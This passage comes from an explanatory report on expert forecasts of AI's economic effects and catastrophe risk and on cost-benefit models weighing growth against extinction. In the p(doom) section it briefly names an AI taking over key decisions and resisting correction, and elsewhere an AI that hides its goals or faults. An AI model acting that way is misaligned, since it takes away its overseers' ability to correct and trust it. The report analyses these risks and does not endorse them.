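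By contrast, the panel expects life satisfaction hardly to change. The world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever happens with AI. Members noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic moved the average much. The forecast benefits are therefore large if measured in years of life but almost zero if measured by life satisfaction. The scale may be insensitive, since people tend to judge their lives against what they are used to.

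### Growth and jobs

Karger and colleagues studied the American economy in more detail. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for an overall forecast that took every possibility into account.

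On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Their median overall forecast for growth was 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. They thought new technology would take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, and that an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains.

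Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 3.5%. Superforecasters expected 4.0%, the public 4.5%, and the AI industry and policy specialists 5.3%. Small differences in annual growth compound over time. Karger and colleagues calculated that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the economists' rapid-progress forecast than under their overall forecast. No group's median came near the 30% annual growth that some writers have considered possible.

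The economists' median forecasts for 2050 show who might receive the gains.

| | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour worked | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Workers' share of national output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income (after inflation) | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Unemployment rate | – | 5% | 6% | 6% |

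The typical household would earn more under rapid progress, but workers would receive a smaller share of total income. The wealthiest 10% of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Someone who cares mainly about living standards may consider this a good outcome, while someone who cares about equality may not.

The unemployment rate doesn't capture most of the effect on work, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. The share of adults who work or are looking for work was about 62% in early 2026. The economists expect it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 under slow AI progress, largely because the population is ageing, and to 55% under rapid progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs.

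Karger and colleagues also tested whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about how it will affect the economy. They separated the two sources of disagreement using each economist's probability of rapid progress and the range of outcomes the economist expected. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from differing views about AI's economic effects. This contradicts Cunningham's (2025) earlier argument that the dispute is about AI and not economics.

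An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that growth will be 2% without rapid progress. Two economists agree that it would be 4% with rapid progress, but one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%. Their expected growth rates are 2.14% and 2.40%, a gap of 0.26 points. Two other economists agree that rapid progress has a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%. Their expected growth rates are 2.14% and 2.84%, a gap of 0.70 points.

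The result is probably right about the direction, but the exact split is less reliable. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists gave ranges and probabilities that contradicted each other. If the result holds, better tests of AI models will not settle the argument about growth, and economists would learn more by studying how quickly firms adopt AI and what happens to the workers it replaces.

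Even agreement about the effects of policies would not settle which ones to adopt. The economists predicted that guaranteeing a government job to anyone who wanted one would raise labour force participation more than any of the five other policies they considered, but only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public.

### Who answers

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147, or about 3%, completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, which probably discouraged busy people despite payment of $100 an hour. The economists who replied were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues found that giving more weight to the under-represented groups made little difference. But weighting by age or continent cannot correct for unknown differences, such as whether people who find AI exciting were more likely to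 accept the invitation.

LEAP has a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute chose prominent people, and the largest group of experts works on AI policy, often at organisations set up to study AI's risks or benefits. But the choice of professions may matter less than it seems. The institute made 408 comparisons between groups of experts in the first three waves and found a statistically significant difference in only 7.8% of them, not far above the 5% expected by chance. The public sample consists largely of people who were unusually engaged in earlier research, although the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

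Elon University's 2026 canvass of experts used a non-random sample, so its percentages describe the people who replied, not experts in general. It is still useful for collecting arguments and worries that a list might have missed. LEAP's sample isn't random either, but LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its results is more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change of respondents. It also asks many questions whose answers the institute can later mark right or wrong.

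### A percentage that was not a probability

Even careful forecasters can misread a question, and so can the people who report their answers. In Wave 1 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, rather than as the predicted share of panel members who would choose that description.

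The share of the panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid is different from the probability that the expert gives to rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. Another expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. That expert's average prediction would be (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%.

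Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the institute corrected both the report and its launch article. The corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, since they can be counted in 2030, while nobody can objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". The correction doesn't fully repair the result, because some panel members may also have thought they were giving a probability, as at least one superforecaster has admitted to doing.

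The mistake affected one of the 18 questions, so it is no reason to reject the rest of the survey. But that question came closest to asking how fast AI would improve, and readers need a probability for that to combine the panel's conditional forecasts.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

The panel's forecasts of AI's abilities have been poor so far, mostly because they underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score meant solving only 5 of 15 problems, but a forecast for five years ahead should have held for longer.

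The same thing happened during Wave 8. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Mathematics is a more striking case. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. That November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

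One surprise does not prove that a forecast was bad, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander notes that some specialists see no general problem with AI forecasts. But if the errors were bad luck, forecasters would overestimate AI progress about as often as they underestimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests.

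Conditional forecasts are partly protected from this error. An assessor who thinks the panel underestimates the chance of rapid progress can replace that probability and keep the rest of the forecast. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, the panel's figures imply a risk of catastrophe by 2100 of (0.14 × 10%) + (0.86 × 2%), or about 3.1%. With a 60% chance, the risk is 6.8%. The assessor still has to trust the panel's estimates of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and the experts' errors about test scores don't show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk of catastrophe.

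### No record for rare events

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, such as who would win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares them with specialists on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. The answers were known by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The tournament therefore gives an assessor little reason to prefer one group when they disagree.

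Even a perfect record on such questions would be weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk by 2030 at 1% and another at 0.08%. If no catastrophe happens, both will look almost perfectly accurate, although the first thought a catastrophe was about 12 times as likely as the second did. Researchers would need hundreds of similar cases to tell which forecaster was more accurate. Across 1,000 cases, the first would expect 10 catastrophes and the second about one.

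People also find very small probabilities hard to express. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the question instead asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

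LEAP's experts have thought about AI far more than most people and are probably less easily swayed by a question's wording. Their estimate of 10% by 2100 is still an informed opinion that nobody can check against experience. An assessor who relies on it should also try 1% and 30% to see whether the decision changes.

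## Cost-benefit models

An assessor who accepts the expert panel's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe under rapid progress still has to decide whether the benefits are worth that risk. Cost-benefit models compare the two by expressing lives and income in the same unit. In these models, the highest extinction risk worth accepting ranges from about 0.001% to more than 90%, depending on the assumptions. Most of that spread comes from how the modellers value life, wealth and the future rather than from what they believe about AI.

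### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the payment would save one of them. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. It is a price for small reductions in risk, and nobody in the group would agree to die for that sum. US agencies use about $10 million or more, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

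Cost-benefit models of AI usually require a value for a year of life. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, that value is about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person if consumption is around $40,000. The best-known model of AI's growth and risk starts from this ratio of 6.

### Jones's stopping rule

Jones published the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and the worked figures are in an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). An advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction g for every year that society runs it, but in each of those years it has a probability d of killing everyone. Society chooses in advance how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live at the new level of consumption for good:

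expected welfare = e^(−dT) × u(c) × N/ρ, where c = c₀e^(gT)

Here e^(−dT) is the chance of survival, c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is the well-being, or "utility", that a person gets from a year at consumption c. N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. Since N and ρ multiply everything else, they don't affect the best choice of T.

To find that choice, consider running the AI for one more year. The gain is a fraction g of consumption, worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. The expected loss is d × u(c). Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns the loss into d × v(c), where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should keep going as long as d × v(c) is smaller than g, and stop when

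v(c) = g/d

With g at 10% and d at 1%, the AI is worth running until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. Today it is worth 6 times, so running the AI for another year brings an expected loss equal to 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and the value of a year of life rises until it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model also determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility (a coefficient of 1) and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen about 55-fold (ln c = 4). That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a coefficient of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes 4.5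 years, at a total risk of 4.4%, which Jones rounds to 4%.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | v(c) | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 57% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 27% | 2.4 | 2.4% |

The answers differ so much because a coefficient above 1 puts a ceiling on well-being. With a coefficient of 2, well-being is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite wealth, so AI can improve a life by at most a sixth through consumption alone. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling. Jones finds coefficients of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Rejecting them for this reason means choosing an assumption partly for the conclusion it leads to, though many readers will agree with him. Studies of how people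 save and take risks support coefficients above 1, but they cover ordinary changes in income, not a 55-fold rise.

### Made-up risks and unequal gains

Jones also tried a yearly risk of 2%, and called both risk figures "completely made up". At 2%, g/d is 5, which is already below today's value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on, regardless of how risk-averse people are. The conclusion changes at a yearly risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. For an AI that doesn't exist, nobody can estimate the yearly risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

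The starting value of 6 is also uncertain. In his 2025 paper, Jones puts American consumption per person at $56,000, which would reduce the ratio to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility and a 2% yearly risk, society should then run the AI for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction, rather than never start it.

Using an average also hides how willingness to gamble varies with consumption. With a coefficient of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and the richer one no more than about 0.8%. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble, but this assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A poor person whose income stays the same gains nothing and should reject any risk. Economists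 expect workers' share of American output to shrink if AI progresses rapidly, so equal growth is an optimistic assumption.

### Longer lives

In a richer version of the model, Jones avoids guessing the risk and calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking. Growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. The death rate is 1% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With a coefficient of 2, welfare is proportional to

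W = 7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

where m is the death rate and r, set at 1%, is the discount rate minus the birth rate. The left-hand term is the value of living at the ceiling of well-being, and the right-hand term subtracts the shortfall that remains because consumption is finite.

Without AI, W is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If AI also leads to medicine that halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, W becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the largest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

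| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, longer lives are worth far more than infinite wealth. The utility from consumption soon approaches an upper limit, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. Jones describes extinction and ordinary death as being in the same units, so medical advances that reduce ordinary deaths can directly offset the risk of extinction.

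However, doubling life expectancy is a very large benefit to assume. The forecasting panel associated rapid AI progress with ten extra years of life, which corresponds to a death rate only about a tenth lower. With that reduction, the same formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 10%.

The baseline matters even more. If safer, specialised AI could halve the death rate by itself, people would live longer either way, and the dangerous system would only raise growth from 2% to 10%. The largest acceptable risk would then be 4.3%, slightly less than if nobody's life got longer. To justify a risk of 29%, an assessor has to show that the new medicine depends on the dangerous system.

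### Discounting and later generations

In this model, people who care about the distant future avoid any risk of extinction only if AI does not change lifespans. In that case, with infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, lowering r from 1% to −0.45% reduces the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discounting disappears, because extinction would forfeit an endless future, while AI improves that future by only a limited amount.

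If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in r raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The birth rate stays fixed in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. With so little discounting, those extra people account for most of the sum. Anyone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself has good reason to reject the 91%. In a simpler example from Jones, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

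A later version of the model discounts each person's own future separately from the welfare of later generations. Tom Houlden's summary for the effective altruism community, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), gives an example in which people discount their own lives at 1% a year. A life expectancy of 100 years is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years, and one of 200 years is worth 1/0.015 = 67. If consumption also becomes infinite, the largest acceptable risk is about 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

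All these calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk of death in both cases, but only extinction would leave no one to rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently and that their view could justify more caution.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and considers how much to spend on making it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 6% of GDP a year. This counts only people alive today. Jones says that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where ordinary cost-benefit analysis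 justifies large spending without giving any weight to future generations. Both results depend on the high value that governments already put on a statistical life.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. People could also lower their own risk of infection by staying at home, but nobody can buy private protection from a rogue AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of what voters would agree to pay.

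The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones assumes in his main case that

- AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives in ten years
- no amount of money can eliminate more than half of that risk
- spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the part that money can reach.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varied one assumption at a time, the best amount ranged from 5.9% (if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable) to 29.5% (if one future generation counts as much as the present one). Across 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was small or the spending did little good.

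These percentages appear to be too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and remove a third of the risk, but removing all of the risk is worth only $100,000 a person. The likely cause is that the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and 15.8% would be right if the risk were 10% instead of 1%.

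The simpler argument still holds after this correction. A programme that cut a 1% risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth $10,000 a person, or about 1.2% of GDP a year for a decade. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of extinction, so it is unknown whether spending that amount would achieve such a cut.

### Growiec and Prettner on doom and abundance

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) split p(doom), the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four steps.

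- p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives.
- p₂ is the chance that such an AI takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the chance that its goals then conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the start resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong.

The probability of doom is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

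If each of the four steps has a 50% chance, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. The chance of a takeover that goes well and brings enormous growth is p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), or about 6%. If the steps instead have chances of 100%, 80%, 10% and 10%, p(doom) is similar, at 15%, but the chance of the good outcome is 65%. Two people with similar estimates of p(doom) may therefore differ tenfold in the chance they give the good outcome. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four steps and offer their own numbers only as illustrations.

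They then calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction worth taking. The figures in the table are based on annual growth of 1.75% without a takeover and 30% after one, with a discount rate of 3%.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They prefer coefficients above 1 and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. For a coefficient of 1.5, the paper's text gives the limit as 0.0028%, but its table gives it as a proportion, 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

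Growiec and Prettner's limits on acceptable risk are much lower than Jones's, partly because of the value they place on life. They attribute their tiny limits to the ceiling on well-being, but Jones's models have a ceiling too. Their results match a calculation in which people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At that level of consumption, people already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest possible well-being, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. If the value is set at 6 with everything else unchanged, the largest acceptable risk for a coefficient of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

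They also assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. If people could keep control and still have 5% growth, a takeover would add less. With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, the acceptable risk would then fall from 16% to about 10%.

A discount rate can obscure how little weight a model gives to the distant future. With a coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that date has only 0.28% of the total weight. Few people would defend that choice if they heard it described without the formula.

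Counting disempowerment as equal to extinction puts a value on a harm that has no market price. A model based only on deaths would give no weight to a future in which everyone survives but an AI makes all the decisions. Someone who thinks life in that future would be half as good as life today should count it as half an extinction, but neither kind of model can show whether that judgement is right.

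### Waiting to learn

According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that delaying the adoption of a technology with large benefits and large harms can be best if the harms are irreversible.

Waiting to adopt an AI can be better when its harms may be irreversible, as an invented example shows. A new AI is worth 20 units if it is safe, but there is a 10% chance that it does irreversible harm worth −100. Adopting it now has an expected value of (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 8. If waiting two years would reveal whether it is safe but lose 2 units of benefit, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, because an unsafe AI would be rejected. Waiting is better, even though adopting the AI now would do more good than harm on average. If people could undo the harm, with a total loss of 5 units, adopting now would be worth 17.5 and there would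 be no reason to wait.

The result depends on learning something during the delay. If the dangers appear only in use, waiting two years would reveal nothing about them, and a limited introduction in a few low-risk fields would be more informative.

Houlden added delay to Jones's stopping rule, along with growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the background growth alone cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%. Jones's simple model made AI look better because it assumed no growth without AI.

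Houlden considered a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30% growth. If the pause reduced the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, it raised welfare by up to 3.3% in some cases with low risk aversion. In the other cases, it lowered welfare slightly because it delayed growth.

He also searched for the best length of pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by about 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He originally found that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and people had low risk aversion or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had found pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not always the best pause overall. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some additional cases. He left the old table in place, so anyone who quotes it will understate the case for a pause.

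### Bostrom's case for launching soon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who will nearly all die within a few decades if nothing changes. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

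(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Discounting matters almost as much. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 discounted years and an expected 1,400 years only about 33, so the limit falls to 44%.

Bostrom's main interest is in when to launch. Suppose that the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. With a death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and no discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

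p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and launching immediately if it starts at 10%.

The acceptable risk depends on how long a person has left to live. By the same formula, someone with 8 years left should want to launch once the risk falls below 54%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. But everyone shares the same launch date, so launching early for the sake of the old would risk the lives of the young.

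The best launch date also changes if future generations count. The relevant hazard is then extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war, rather than individual death. If that hazard were 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and superintelligence would remove it, the best time to launch would be when the risk from launching had fallen to 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years instead of nine. In an earlier model of this trade-off, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), risks of a few percent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and people who cared only about their own survival would accept more.

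Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong predicted that people would cite Bostrom's paper in favour of acceleration even though its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the focus on existing people as a complete view, but thinks it could be part of a better one. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but because the view is incomplete, nobody should quote the 97% as an acceptable risk.

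### Whether a pause is feasible

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study, then slows as they solve the easier problems. Under this assumption, the best course is often to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. The pause would have to come earlier if a finished system were already too dangerous to study safely or could hide its faults.

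These models assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date. In practice, several companies and governments would have to agree, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. Research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Faster computers could accumulate during a pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading developer less likely to go wrong, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but the leading developers are only months apart, so such a pause would be short.

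The formula can represent a badly run pause as a lower rate of safety progress. If the risk fell by 2% a year instead of 10%, the best time to launch for people alive today would be when the risk reached 54%. A starting risk of 50% is already below that, so they should launch at once, since most of them would die of other causes before waiting made much difference. With the same slow progress, someone who counts future generations and keeps the 0.1% yearly hazard should wait more than a century.

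## The same question put through each method

The question is whether society would be better off with rapid AI progress by 2030 than with slow progress. Some methods can't answer it, and the others give different answers.

In Karger and colleagues' slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In their rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI can already finish about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, so slow progress would now mean little further improvement in software.

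None of the forecasters, officials or economists made the calculations below. They are illustrations, built partly from published forecasts and partly from invented numbers.

### Scores, questionnaires and scenarios

An ABCD group could score each world separately. For rapid progress, it could reuse the invented table for AI that does most research, where the positive side led by 1.35 to 1.05. For slow progress, if the group lowered the rating for medical research from 3 to 2 and the rating for job loss from 2 to 1, the positive side would lead by 1.15 to 0.90. Rapid progress would then score slightly better, with a lead of 0.30 against 0.25.

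The risk of catastrophe has no effect on this result as long as both worlds get the same rating for it. The expert panel's median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If the group treats catastrophe and loss of control as the same event, both chances are "low" and get a rating of 1, so the entry subtracts 0.15 from each world's score. If the group rated the 5% chance a 2 instead, the lead under rapid progress would fall to 0.15 and slow progress would win.

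Impact assessments and release frameworks can't answer the question, because an impact assessment needs a particular system and a release framework needs a particular model. Even if officials assessed every new system, they would miss the combined effects of many systems, such as mass unemployment.

The five UK scenarios describe worlds like these. Take-Off is close to rapid progress, and Slow Burn is the closest to slow progress, although AI writes nearly all code in it. One reader might prefer Take-Off for its decades of scientific breakthroughs, while another might reject it because the leading AI hides its goals. The scenarios have no probabilities or common unit, so readers cannot use them to settle the question.

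### A price on the extra risk

An assessor can produce a ranking by combining forecasts with a cost-benefit model, because the panel and the economists considered much the same scenarios. In February 2026 the panel also answered a shortened version of the economists' survey.

By 2050, the forecast risk of catastrophe is 4 percentage points higher under rapid progress. If a catastrophe killed just 10% of people, about the minimum under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the extra risk of death for each person would be

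0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%

At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $40,000 to each American.

Faster economic growth is the benefit to weigh against the extra risk. The economists' median forecast under slow progress is 2.0% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Under rapid progress it is 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second, or about 3.4% on average. If the population stays constant and American consumption per person grows as fast as the economy from Jones's figure of $56,000, consumption per person reaches about $92,000 after 25 years of slow progress and $129,000 after 25 years of rapid progress. The difference over the whole period adds up to about $396,000 per person, ten times the cost of the extra risk.

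That total ignores the falling value of extra consumption. The assessor can correct for this by comparing well-being, u(c), in the two worlds each year and converting the difference back into today's money:

value of growth = sum over 25 years of [u(c under rapid) − u(c under slow)] ÷ u′(c today)

The result depends on risk aversion. The last column of the table gives the death toll at which the extra 4 points of risk would cancel the growth.

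| Coefficient of risk aversion | Value of the extra growth per person | Share of people a catastrophe must kill for slow progress to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts equally) | $396,000 | 99% |
| 1 | $248,000 | 62% |
| 2 | $160,000 | 40% |
| 3 | $107,000 | 27% |

With a 10% death toll, rapid progress wins in every row. If the catastrophe killed everyone, slow progress would win in every row, though only narrowly in the first row.

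The result also depends on the probability. With a coefficient of 2 and a 10% death toll, slow progress is better only if rapid progress adds more than 16 percentage points of risk, which is four times the forecast. If everyone would die, the threshold falls to 1.6 points.

### Health, household income and happiness

The table leaves out health. As in Jones's models, longer lives can justify a risk that extra income cannot. A person with 40 years left loses 1.6 years of expected life from an extra 4-point risk that everyone dies, and about two months if the catastrophe kills only 10% of people. The panel expects life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher under rapid progress. People alive today might get only a fraction of that, but even one extra year each would be worth about $250,000. Adding the value of the growth, at a coefficient of 2, brings the total to $410,000, slightly more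 than the $400,000 cost of a 4-point risk of extinction.

The same calculation counts only people alive today. To give some weight to later generations, Jones added one generation as large as the present one, which tripled the value at stake. The extinction risk would then cost $1.2 million per living person, and slow progress would again be the better choice unless the later generation also gained a lot from AI.

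Average consumption also doesn't show who receives the growth. The economists expect the typical American household to earn $3,954 a year more under rapid than slow progress in 2030, and $8,136 more in 2050. If the gap widens steadily between those dates and a household has 2.5 people, the total is about $54,000 per person over 25 years, or $43,000 with a coefficient of 2. The lower figure is barely more than the $40,000 cost of the extra risk, so slow progress would be the better choice if a catastrophe killed 11% of people instead of 10%.

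Changing the unit of measurement can reverse the ranking even if the forecasts stay the same. If the assessor counts only deaths, slow progress ranks higher. A 4-percentage-point higher chance of losing at least 800 million people under rapid progress means at least 32 million more expected deaths by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expect rapid progress to result in about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. If that gap grew steadily from zero in 2026, rapid progress would save about 14 million lives. A cure for cancer could change the ranking.

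Slow progress is also expected to be slightly better for happiness. Karger and colleagues' economists forecast average American life satisfaction in 2050 at 6.7 out of 10 under slow progress and 6.5 under rapid progress. For income, by contrast, the forecast is higher under rapid progress.

### Why the medians don't strictly combine

The joint calculation multiplies and subtracts medians as if one person held all of them, and perhaps nobody does. Suppose three experts give these answers:

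| | Extra risk of catastrophe | Share of people it would kill | Extra risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1 point | 60% | 0.6% |
| Second expert | 4 points | 10% | 0.4% |
| Third expert | 10 points | 30% | 3.0% |
| Median | 4 points | 30% | 0.6% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 1.2%, twice the median of the experts' own results. The average of those results is about 1.3%. Subtracting medians can mislead in the same way, so the typical expert may not believe that rapid progress adds exactly 4 points of risk.

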